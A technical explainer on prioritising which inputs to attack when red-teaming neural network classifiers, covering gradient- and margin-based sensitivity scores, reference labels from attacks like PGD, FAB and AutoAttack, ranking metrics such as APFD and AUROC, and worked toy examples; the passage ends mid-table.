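# Sensitivity-based methods for choosing which inputs to test first when red-teaming neural networks

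## What is being ranked, and why the order matters

Red-teaming a neural network means attacking it, usually before release, to find inputs on which it fails. One common form starts from ordinary inputs that the network handles correctly, such as photographs, and searches for a slightly altered version of each that the network gets wrong. The search is slow, and testers usually have far more inputs than they have time to attack. Sensitivity-based methods give each input a score that is quick to compute, based on how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in that input. The tester then attacks the inputs in order of score.

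Order matters most when failures are a minority. Suppose a tester has 10,000 inputs, of which 600 would fail under attack, and can thoroughly attack only 500. Choosing the 500 at random would expose about 30 failures, and a perfect ranking would expose 500. Ranking by a useful score would expose somewhere between 30 and 500, and ranking by a bad one can expose fewer than 30. If 9,000 of the 10,000 would fail, random choice would already find about 450 failures, and the tester may as well skip the ranking.

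The ranking covers all 10,000 inputs, even though most will never be attacked. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) distinguishes ranking from selection, which picks a subset and discards the rest. A tester can turn a ranking into a selection by cutting the list at any point, so if the budget grows from 500 attacks to 700, the tester continues down the same list.

### What an attack does and what it costs

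*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by applying a small, well-crafted change to a real one so that the model gives the wrong output. The change is called an adversarial perturbation. For example, a changed picture of a panda still looks like a panda, but the classifier no longer labels it "panda".

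Small random changes to an input rarely make a network misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, who first reported that small adversarial changes can do so in deep networks, compared the two on handwritten digits in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For one small network, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. They described the failures as "pockets" around each input that random sampling seldom hits, so they used optimisation to find them. Finding the smallest change that causes an error is hard, so they used an approximation.

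A standard modern attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), finds the direction of change that most increases the model's error, takes a small step that way, pulls the result back inside the permitted distance, and repeats. Because the search can stall, testers restart it from several points. The deep setting in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) is 200 steps from each of five starts, or 1,000 gradient calculations for one input. At that rate, the tester's 500 attacks take 500,000 gradient calculations. A score that needs one gradient per input takes 10,000 for the whole collection, as many as ten attacks. Not every attack uses gradients, so *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) counts queries to the model instead and shares a fixed total among several attacks. The testing budget is that total, whatever the unit.

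### The paradox of measuring first

To attack the least robust inputs first, a tester needs to know how robust each input is, and the usual way to find out is to search its neighbourhood for failures. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a paradox, because the robustness measurement was meant to show which neighbourhoods are worth searching. A lighter attack does not solve the problem, since ten steps from each of five starts on all 10,000 inputs also takes 500,000 gradient calculations, which is the entire budget.

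A tester can rank inputs without attacking them first by predicting their robustness from indicators that need no search, such as the size of a gradient at the input, or the distance between the model's output there and its nearest output for data with a different label. The tester multiplies the indicator by an estimate of how common such inputs are, then attacks the inputs at the top of the list. This works only if the indicator tracks robustness, and the tester can check that only by attacking some inputs.

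Light attacks still make sense as a screen when there are few candidates. *Margin-Drop Coordinates* ranks whole models by a measure of drift recorded during a ten-step attack, then uses the ranking to decide which ones to test with the 200-step version. The 11 models selected this way were all among the 17 that lost at least 20 percentage points of measured robustness under the deeper attack. Screening thousands of inputs requires a method that uses less compute per candidate than a ten-step attack.

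### A classifier with two inputs

We can define the terms with a toy model that takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and chooses between classes A and B. It computes a raw output, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the larger logit. The logit for A is 4x₁, and the logit for B is x₁² + x₂. At the point P = (1, 1), the logits are 4 and 2, so the model picks A. The logit margin is the gap between the largest and second-largest logits, which is 2 here.

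A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a perturbation. The maximum norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, and the Euclidean norm is the straight-line length of the perturbation. The perturbation limit ε is the largest change the test allows, measured in the chosen norm. With the maximum norm and ε = 0.6, an attack may move x₁ and x₂ by up to 0.6 each. The input margin is the size of the smallest change that alters the decision. An input is vulnerable when its input margin is no larger than ε.

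Computing the input margin exactly is the slow step, and derivatives provide a faster way to estimate it. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs, has four entries at P. The logit for A rises by 4 per unit of x₁ and does not change with x₂, while the logit for B rises by 2 per unit of x₁ and by 1 per unit of x₂. Subtracting B's row from A's gives (2, −1), the gradient of the gap. Lowering x₁ or raising x₂ therefore shrinks the gap.

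Linearisation means assuming that these rates hold all the way. If both coordinates move by t in the harmful direction, the linearised gap falls by 3t and reaches zero at t = 0.67. The true gap is 2 − 3t − t², because the model curves, and it reaches zero at t = 0.56. Repeating the exercise at two more points gives this table:

| Point | Logit margin | Input margin predicted by linearisation | True input margin |
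|---|---|---|---|
| P = (1, 1) | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Q = (2, 3) | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| R = (2, 3.2) | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

The predictions for Q and R are far too high. At x₁ = 2 the gap has zero slope in x₁, so the linearised model leaves out x₁, even though the gap changes as soon as x₁ moves away from 2.

At ε = 0.6, linearisation predicts that all three points survive, but P and R fail. Its order (P, R, Q) still puts both failures ahead of the survivor, which is all that a ranking has to do. The logit margin gives the order R, Q, P, so the second attack is wasted on Q. At ε = 0.54, only R fails. Linearisation ranks P first, so the first attack finds nothing, while the logit margin ranks R first. A score can therefore be badly wrong about distances and still rank well, and which of two scores ranks better can depend on the perturbation limit.

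### Two roots: large gradients and growing forecast errors

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples arise from the largely linear behaviour of deep networks, not from extreme nonlinearity, as many researchers had first thought. In a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in the direction that raises the output increases the output by εmn. With thousands of pixels, this increase can be large even though no pixel changes by more than ε, whereas the effects of random shifts mostly cancel.

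If networks behave roughly like this, one gradient should be enough to attack them, and it often was. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, a one-gradient attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of examples. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) made the link between vulnerability and gradient size precise and found that first-order predictions closely matched the measured damage.

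That evidence supports using gradients as scores only indirectly, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues related vulnerability to gradient size averaged over inputs. A tester needs to know which of two inputs to the same network will fail first, and a relationship that holds on average can still rank individual inputs poorly.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) also gives evidence against the linear explanation itself. It traced networks along straight lines through their input space and found more nonlinearity in the direction of the one-gradient attack than in random directions. The paper treats this as falsifying the explanation's basic assumption. The effect on ranking is harder to judge, because a path can cross many linear pieces while its overall slope changes little, and the toy model shows that an order can hold even when the distance estimates are poor. Only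 attacks on real networks can show how often the order holds.

Meteorologists had developed a similar calculation decades earlier, after observing that small errors in today's measurements can ruin next week's forecast. In *A study of the predictability of a 28-variable atmospheric model*, Lorenz (1965) ran a simplified atmosphere model for 64 simulated days. At two-day intervals in the simulation, Lorenz changed each of the 28 variables slightly, one at a time, and reran the model for two days. The differences from the undisturbed run form the columns of an "error matrix", in effect a Jacobian of the later state with respect to the starting state. Multiplying successive matrices gives the error growth over longer periods. Lorenz (1982) called this the first systematic study of error growth.

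Over sixteen four-day periods, the fastest-growing small error grew by a factor of between 3.7 and 126.3, depending on the starting state. A brief look at the weather maps revealed no obvious feature that distinguished the periods of fastest growth.

Lorenz also faced the budget problem. A larger model of the time had 5,184 variables, too many to nudge separately. Lorenz advised trying only a few errors on each starting state and using the saved computing time to test more starting states.

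Later forecasters developed singular vectors, which Diaconescu and Laprise (2012) define as the perturbations that, in linear theory, grow fastest over a finite time in a given measure of size. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) still uses them to choose initial perturbations, according to its *IFS Documentation* (2026). Forecasters mostly choose among perturbations to today's weather, whereas a red-teamer can use the same growth rates to choose among starting states. Vulnerability also depends on the starting state's distance from failure, because a fast-growing error does no harm if the system starts far enough away.

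### Many failures, the worst failure, or the failure rate

A tester also has to decide what the 500 attacks are for. An engineer repairing a model wants to find many failures quickly, so many of the inputs near the top of the list should produce failures. A tester worried about a single disaster needs to find the worst failure, whether that means the one with the smallest perturbation or the one that does the most damage, and the rest of the order hardly matters. A regulator may care mainly about how common failures are. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) links that aim to acceptance and certification.

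A search method that works well for one goal can work poorly for another. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that a search for individual failures often settles on just one, for example the likeliest or the worst, and leaves the others unexplored.

Finding failures conflicts more sharply with estimating their rate. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 ways of choosing inputs. They counted ordinary mistakes and did not attack the chosen inputs, but the same reasoning applies to red-teaming. In classification, the method that found the most failures scored inputs by their distance from the training data, measured inside the network. In test sets averaging 125 inputs, it found about 105 mistakes, compared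 with about 16 for random choice in the same settings. But accuracy estimates based on its selections were off by 73 percentage points, compared with 2 for random choice. A sample made up mostly of failures helps an engineer find faults, but a regulator cannot use it to estimate the failure rate, at least without correcting for how the tester chose the inputs.

Counting failures can also reward finding the same fault repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues group mistakes into clusters and treat each cluster as a distinct underlying fault. In one of their settings, built on film reviews, choosing inputs by the same score exposed 123 mistakes in only two clusters, while random choice exposed 21 in four.

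Finding failures and estimating accuracy sometimes conflict as aims, but modest gains on both seem possible. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) studied models that classify source code, inspecting 200 inputs at a time. In detecting duplicated code, one failure-seeking strategy found about 92 failures against 41 for random choice, but its typical error in estimating accuracy was more than four times as large. In detecting technical debt (code that will be costly to maintain), another strategy did modestly better than random choice on both counts, with about 92 failures against 80 and an error of 0.028 against 0.034. Other strategies found more failures in that task, up to 126.

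### What the tester needs access to

Some scores need only the model's outputs, such as the output-distance indicator of Huang and colleagues and, if the tester can see logits, the logit margin. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) calls such methods black-box and those that need the model's internal workings white-box. Gradient scores are white-box because they require the weights and software that can differentiate through the model, which a developer normally has but an outside tester of a commercial system often lacks.

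If a model runs forward in time and the tester can set its starting state and rerun it, a third option is to use differences between runs in place of derivatives, as Lorenz did. The number of runs can be smaller than the number of variables. Winkler, Denhard and Schmitt (2019), in *Krylov Methods for Adjoint-Free Singular Vector Based Perturbations in Dynamical Systems*, use successive runs to build a small set of promising directions. In a shallow-water model with 1,587 variables, about 40 directions recovered close to 80% of the largest growth factor. This takes far fewer than 1,587 runs, but still requires dozens for every starting state in the ranking.

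## Deciding what counts as vulnerable and how to score a ranking

Before computing any scores, a tester has to decide what "most vulnerable" means. At least four definitions are in use, and the same inputs can rank differently under each.

### Four targets

One target is the input margin. Another is success within ε, which records only whether that margin is at most ε. A tester who knows every input's margin can work out which inputs fail at any ε, but a list of failures at a single ε doesn't show which of two failing inputs has the smaller margin.

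Both of these targets depend only on the single worst change. A third target is the share of the neighbourhood that fails. Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate the probability that a change drawn at random from a chosen distribution causes a failure. This probability can be very small even when the input margin is small, as the "pockets" of Szegedy and colleagues suggest, so Webb and colleagues use a sampling method for rare events. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses a similar measure called adversarial density. The share suits a tester who is more concerned with sensor noise than with an attacker. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, most researchers look for the worst case instead.

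Severity measures how bad the resulting mistake is. Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, use the distance in meaning between the wrong label and the right one, so mistaking one kind of finch for another is less severe than mistaking a finch for a fungus. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses a cost matrix, a table that gives the harm of each confusion between classes. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023), a zero in the matrix means an attacker has no significant incentive to cause that confusion. If every confusion for a class has a zero in the matrix, the tester can leave that class out of the queue.

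In the toy classifier, the order of two inputs depends on how they are scored. P ranks first by input margin, with 0.56 against 0.62 for Q. If the tester sets ε = 1, both fail, so success within ε cannot separate them. But if all changes within that limit are equally likely, Q ranks first because 16.7% of them cause a failure there, compared with 13.8% at P. Q has the higher rate because moving x₁ in either direction can lead to a failure, whereas at P only lowering x₁ helps an attacker.

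Accounting for severity can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a tiny change makes a model classify one stop sign as a give-way sign, and a slightly larger change makes it classify another as a speed-limit sign. Ranking by input margin puts the first stop sign ahead, but the speed-limit mistake is more dangerous.

A tester who will report results at several values of ε needs a more accurate score than a tester who has fixed ε in advance. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that the logit margin separates vulnerable from robust inputs perfectly at every ε only if it orders all inputs by their input margins. The same argument applies to any score. Suppose a score ranks input X as more vulnerable than input Y, although Y has the smaller input margin. At any ε between the two margins, Y is vulnerable and X is not, so no cut-off on the score can classify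 both correctly. At one fixed ε, a score can separate the vulnerable inputs from the robust ones perfectly even if it misorders the inputs within each group.

### Reference labels from strong attacks

To check a ranking, the tester needs reference labels for a sample of inputs, either the input margin or at least whether each input is vulnerable at ε. Ideally these would come from verification, which *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines as proving that no adversarial input exists within ε. Exact verification is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Verifiers therefore either approximate or use more computation, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs test cases whose robustness follows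 from analysis, so their labels are certain. These cases are useful for testing verifiers, but they don't provide labels for a tester's own inputs to an existing network.

In practice, most labels come from strong attacks. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier misclassify it. At each step, it linearises the classifier at the current point to estimate where the decision changes, then moves towards that boundary with a bias towards the original input. Once it finds a misclassified point, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original and searches for a closer one.

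FAB returns a distance, so one run gives labels for every ε, while PGD normally needs a new run for each ε. On 1,000 small colour images, with 100 restarts each, FAB took 12,093 seconds and PGD took 31,900 seconds to cover five values of ε. Skipping images that had already failed at a smaller ε could reduce PGD's time.

AutoAttack labels each input as vulnerable or not at a fixed ε. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it from four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, FAB, and Square Attack, which queries the model without using gradients. An input counts as vulnerable if any of the four succeeds. Using different attacks matters because any one of them can fail for reasons specific to its design, such as a badly chosen step size.

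Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers and measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly even under attack. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it is the ultimate attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the best known accuracy for each defence beside AutoAttack's figure.

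A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the input margin, because a smaller change might also have worked. Suppose P's true margin is 0.56, but an attack stops after finding a failure at distance 0.60. A tester with ε = 0.58 will then label P robust. A "vulnerable" label is therefore certain, but a better attack may overturn a "robust" one.

PGD can greatly overestimate a model's robust accuracy. Croce and Hein attacked one image classifier at ε = 8/255, which allows each pixel value to change by up to eight of its 255 brightness steps. The classifier's robust accuracy was 90.2% under PGD but 0.3% under FAB. Its logits were so large that the gradient PGD follows had rounded to zero, a form of gradient masking. Dividing the logits by a million doesn't change the model's decisions, but it lowered robust accuracy under PGD to 12.9%, and a larger step size lowered it further to 2.5%.

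Labels like these can make a gradient score look better than it is. If gradient masking keeps both the score and the attack from detecting a failure, the input is scored and labeled as safe, and the tester counts the score as correct. FAB avoids the rounding problem, but it is not fully independent of the scores, because its first step computes the linear distance estimate, which a tester may well be using as the score. At least one of the attacks used to produce the labels should therefore be one that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack.

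Ngnawé and colleagues cross-checked their labels in a similar way. They ran FAB on 10,000 test images without a distance limit, calculated the share that were correctly classified and had estimated margins above 8/255, and compared it with AutoAttack's robust accuracy. Across the models, the two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and by 0.48 points on its 100-class counterpart. This supports the totals, but the two attacks could still disagree about individual images.

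### Measuring the quality of a ranking

Kendall's tau compares a ranking with the true order of input margins. It is the number of input pairs ranked in the right order minus the number ranked in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and a random one averages 0.

For the toy classifier, linearisation and the logit margin each misorder one of the three pairs, so both have a tau of 0.33. Yet each was the better ranking at one of the two limits tried earlier. Tau averages over all the places where ε could fall, including many that don't matter to a particular tester.

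The other common measures need only yes-or-no labels:

- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable input ranks above a randomly chosen robust one.
- The false positive rate at 95% recall is the share of robust inputs that the tester attacks before reaching 95% of the vulnerable ones.
- Top-k recall is the share of all vulnerable inputs that appear among the first k.
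- APFD (average percentage of faults detected) rewards a ranking for placing vulnerable inputs early, wherever the testing budget happens to end.

If m of n inputs are vulnerable and they appear at positions o₁ to oₘ, then

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + oₘ)/(mn) + 1/(2n).

Suppose three of ten inputs are vulnerable. The first ranking puts them 1st, 2nd and 10th. These positions add up to 13, so APFD is 1 − 13/30 + 1/20 = 0.617. The second ranking puts them 3rd, 4th and 5th, which add up to 12, so APFD is 0.65.

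| Measure | Ranking one | Ranking two | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| APFD | 0.617 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Top-3 recall | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| False positive rate at 95% recall (lower is better) | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.75 |

Ranking two does better than ranking one on every measure except top-3 recall, where it is barely above chance. Ranking one is still the better choice for a tester who can run only three attacks, because it finds two failures instead of one. If the tester must find all three failures, ranking two is better because it takes five attacks instead of ten.

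APFD and AUROC agree here because they contain the same information. With three vulnerable inputs out of ten, APFD can only range from 0.15 to 0.85. *DeepGini* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2019) rescales it so that the worst possible order scores 0 and the best scores 1. When no scores are tied, the rescaled APFD equals the AUROC, so reporting both is redundant.

For a tester who can run only a fixed number of attacks, the most relevant measure is top-k recall, with k set to that number. This recall cannot reach 1 when there are more vulnerable inputs than attacks. With 600 vulnerable inputs and 500 attacks, for example, a perfect ranking scores only 0.83. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* avoids this limit by dividing the number of failures found by the number of tests or the total number of failures, whichever is smaller.

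The false positive rate at 95% recall suits a tester who needs to find almost every failure. In the collection of 10,000 inputs, a rate of 20% would mean 1,880 wasted attacks to find 570 failures, far more than a budget of 500 allows.

### Inputs that are already wrong

Much of the research on ordering tests for neural networks is about finding inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. The main expense in that work is paying people to label the inputs, and the ranking determines which ones they label first. In red-teaming, by contrast, the tester already knows the right answers, and running the attack takes the most computation.

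The standard example is DeepGini, by Feng and colleagues, which converts the logits into class probabilities and subtracts the sum of their squares from 1. An input with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 scores 0.64, and one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 scores 0.34, so people label the less certain prediction first. On 10,000 handwritten digits, DeepGini reached an APFD of 0.984, compared with 0.658 for the best rival methods, which favour inputs that exercise new parts of the network.

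*Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) compared the spread of the output probabilities with two more elaborate signals: how much predictions vary when the tester randomly switches off parts of the network, and how unusual the network's internal activity is compared with its activity on training data. On handwritten digits, all three performed about equally well. The switching-off method also works for networks that output a number instead of a class, such as one that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway.

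*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks inputs by combining how much the model's predictions varied across 30 training checkpoints with the gap between its two largest output probabilities. It scores each ranking by RAUC, the area under the curve of failures found divided by the area for a perfect ranking. On one CIFAR-10 network, the method scored 0.952, compared with 0.942 for ranking by the model's confidence in its answer.

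Several of these papers also report results on "adversarial" data, which are easy to misread. The methods ranked altered images from attacks the researchers had already run. A good result shows that a score can pick out the altered images that fool the model, but not that it could have chosen which original images to attack. The ranking also comes too late to save the computation it was meant to save, because the tester has already run the attacks.

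Failures are also so common in such data that a random order can score highly. If a share p of the inputs fail, a random order has a RAUC of about 1/(2 − p), which is 0.5 when failures are rare and 0.83 when 80% of inputs fail. Liu and colleagues report 0.51 to 0.65 for random order on clean data and an average of 0.83 on altered data. Their own method scores 0.94 on altered data, which is a much smaller gain over random order than it first appears.

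*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* also ranks altered images and reports that its method puts failures earlier than rival methods do. But the method's rescaled APFD stays between 0.49 and 0.51 in all 24 settings, which is what a random order would give. Some of the detection rates the paper gives for other methods are above 1, which its formula cannot produce.

A red-teamer should remove misclassified inputs before ranking and report them separately. These inputs fail without any perturbation, and the model tends to have low confidence on them, so leaving them in would inflate the measured performance of a confidence-based ranking.

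### The baselines to beat

Any proposed score has to beat a random order on the same inputs and labels. A single shuffle can do well by chance, so the tester should use the average result over many shuffles or calculate the expected result directly.

Output confidence is a harder baseline to beat. It needs only one run of the model per input and no gradient. The tester can rank inputs by the largest output probability or by the logit margin, lowest first. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the DeepGini comparison with 32,200 trained models. They confirmed that DeepGini outperforms methods based on internal activity, but found that the largest output probability did just as well.

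With two classes, the two scores always produce the same order, because both depend only on how far the larger probability is above one half. The scores gave identical results in Liu and colleagues' two-class tests on film reviews.

Weiss and Tonella looked for ordinary mistakes, so their result does not establish how well confidence predicts successful attacks. Confidence may well be a strong baseline for attacks too, since Ngnawé and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.86 between logit margins and input margins in models trained to resist attack. A gradient score takes more computation than confidence, so confidence is the better choice if the two perform equally well.

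## Scoring a classifier's inputs from one gradient calculation

A gradient measures how quickly a model's output changes as the input changes, which output confidence alone doesn't show. Calculating it takes about as much computation as one step of an attack. A tester can use it to measure how fast the model's loss rises, or to estimate how far the input is from the point where the model's decision changes.

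### How much a small change can raise the loss

Training reduces the loss, and PGD searches for input changes that increase it. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. This loss is near zero when that probability is near one, and it grows as the probability falls.

Let g be the gradient of the loss at an input, with one entry per pixel. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about g·δ, which is the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient entry times the change in that pixel. The attacker wants the δ that makes this sum largest within the limit ε, and the best choice depends on the norm:

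- Under the maximum norm (ℓ∞), each pixel can move by up to ε whatever the others do. The attacker moves every pixel by the full ε, up where its entry in g is positive and down where it is negative. The loss rises by about ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.
- Under the Euclidean norm (ℓ2), moving one pixel further leaves less room for the others. The best perturbation points along the gradient, δ = εg/‖g‖₂, and the loss rises by about ε‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the gradient's Euclidean length.

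If the loss gradient is g = (3, −4) and the size limit is ε = 0.1, the change that raises the loss most under the maximum norm is (0.1, −0.1), which raises it by about 0.7. Under the Euclidean norm, it is (0.06, −0.08), which raises the loss by about 0.5.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state that, to first order, an attack of size ε can raise the loss by at most ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. This dual norm is the largest first-order change in the loss that a perturbation of unit size can produce. If the perturbation's size is measured in the ℓp norm, the dual norm is the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

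The loss-gradient score is that dual norm, and the tester attacks the inputs with the largest scores first. ε is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the order.

*RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same number, but to check whether an altered version of an ordinary input is already as damaging as it can be. Under the maximum norm, its measure is ε‖g‖₁ minus the first-order gain from the changes already made. A value near zero means that the search has converged, so the paper treats low values as a sign of a strong attack. At an unaltered input there is nothing to subtract, so the measure equals ε times the loss-gradient score, and a low value suggests low sensitivity. A tester who reuses the paper's code to rank unaltered inputs therefore has to reverse the sort order.

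### Estimating the distance to the decision boundary

An attack succeeds when a rival class's logit catches up with that of the predicted class, so it makes sense to work with the gap between them. Let m be the gap between the predicted class and one rival, and let h be the gradient of that gap. By the same argument as for the loss, a perturbation of size ε can shrink the linearised gap by at most ε times the dual norm of h. The linearised gap therefore reaches zero at a distance of

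d = m / (dual norm of h).

The linear distance estimate is the smallest d over all rival classes, because an attacker only has to reach one of them. At the toy classifier's point P, where the gap is 2 and the gradient is (2, −1), the estimate is 0.67 under the maximum norm, as found earlier, and 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 under the Euclidean norm.

The class with the second-largest logit is not always the nearest alternative. Suppose a model labels a photograph "cat". The logit gap to "dog" is 2 with a gradient norm of 4, and the gap to "fox" is 3 with a gradient norm of 10. Dividing each gap by its gradient norm gives a distance of 0.5 to "dog" and 0.3 to "fox", so "fox" is nearer even though "dog" has the larger logit.

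*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) derives this formula for any ℓp norm with p of at least 1, and uses it in training to push the boundary away from the data. The formula is exact for a linear classifier, but for a neural network it can be too high or too low. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) scores each sample by the reciprocal of its smallest successful perturbation, and describes the linearised version as a conservative lower bound. The toy classifier is a counterexample, because a change of 0.56 is enough at P, which is less than the formula gives.

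A true lower bound takes more work to compute. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) divides the gap by the largest gradient norm within some radius of the input, instead of the norm at the input. The guaranteed distance is the smaller of that quotient and the radius. Within 0.5 of P, the gradient norm never exceeds 4, so the guaranteed distance is 2/4, or 0.5. The true margin of 0.56 lies between this guaranteed distance and the linear estimate.

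Finding the largest gradient in a whole neighbourhood is hard for a deep network. Hein and Andriushchenko derived bounds for kernel methods, an older family of classifiers, and for networks with one hidden layer. They note that the complexity grows rapidly with more layers. A tester who only wants to decide which inputs to test first does not need a guaranteed bound. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) computes a score from the model's local geometry to predict how much computation several attacks will need, and does not present the score as a certified distance.

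### The first step of DeepFool

The linear distance estimate is also the length of the first step in DeepFool, a well-known attack (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). DeepFool linearises the classifier at the input, computes d for every rival and moves to the nearest linearised boundary. If the label hasn't changed, it repeats these steps from the new point. With two classes, this is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

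In the original experiments, DeepFool typically needed fewer than three steps, so a full run takes only a few times as much computation as the score. It gives the tester a confirmed failure, but not necessarily a better distance estimate. From P, the first step under the maximum norm leads to (0.33, 1.67), where the model already picks class B, so DeepFool stops and returns 0.67, the same value as the score. Croce and Hein point out that DeepFool has no mechanism for staying close to the original input, and they designed FAB partly to correct this.

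### The procedure and what it costs

The tester first removes the inputs that the model already gets wrong, then scores the rest:

```
for each correctly classified input x:
    z = logits(x)                            # one forward pass
    c = class with the largest logit
    for each of the k next-largest classes j:
        h = gradient of (z[c] - z[j]) at x   # one backward pass
        d[j] = (z[c] - z[j]) / (dual_norm(h) + 0.000001)
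    score[x] = smallest d[j]
attack the inputs in order, smallest score first
```

A forward pass runs the model on an input, and a backward pass works back through the model to compute a gradient. Each input needs one forward pass and k backward passes, one for each rival class tested. With ten classes, testing all nine rivals on 10,000 inputs takes 90,000 gradient calculations, the same number as 90 of the 1,000-gradient attacks described earlier. Testing only the runner-up takes one gradient per input. With 1,000 classes, testing every rival takes 999 gradients per input, about as many as one attack, so the tester might as well attack each input directly.

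Elsayed and colleagues used all nine rivals for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but only one for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where adding more increased the computation without improving performance. They were training a model, though, and a ranking might benefit more from extra rivals. Croce and Hein aim some of AutoAttack's component attacks at nine rival classes, and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists the number of classes to test as a setting of its DeepFool attack.

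Leaving out rivals can only raise the estimate, so a vulnerable input may look safe. An untested class has a gap at least as large as those tested, so it can be the nearest only if its gap closes faster than theirs, as with "fox". To choose k, the tester can score a few hundred inputs against every rival and count how often the nearest one falls outside the top k.

The small constant in the pseudocode, which Elsayed and colleagues also use, prevents division by zero. An input whose gradient is zero gets a very large score and goes to the bottom of the queue. The tester should list such inputs separately, because a zero gradient can also be a sign of gradient masking.

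### Three inputs in three different orders

The estimate combines the logit margin with the steepness of the gap, and either one alone can give a different order. In this example, each input has only one rival class:

| Input | Logit margin | Gradient norm of the gap | Linear distance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 |

Ranking the inputs by gradient norm, largest first, gives the order A, B, C. Ranking them by logit margin, smallest first, gives C, B, A, and ranking them by the linear distance estimate gives B, A, C.

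The gap at A shrinks quickly as the input changes, but it starts out large. C has the least confident prediction, but its logits barely respond to changes in the input, so an attacker would need a large change to flip the prediction. If linearisation is accurate and ε = 0.55, only B is vulnerable, and testing in the order given by either of the simpler scores would start with an input that isn't.

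The gradient helps only to the extent that its norm differs between inputs. If every input had a gradient norm of 5, dividing the logit margins by it would not change their order, and the backward passes would be wasted. The tester can check this before running any attacks by computing the norms for a small sample and comparing their spread with that of the margins.

### Why logits work better than the loss

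With two classes, the cross-entropy loss of a correctly classified input is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the logit margin. Its gradient norm is the gradient norm of the gap multiplied by 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is the probability the model gives to the wrong class. That factor shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. Two inputs show the effect:

| | Confident input | Less confident input |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 20 | 1 |
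| Gradient norm of the gap | 100 | 1 |
| Linear distance estimate | 0.2 | 1 |
| Loss-gradient score | 0.0000002 | 0.27 |

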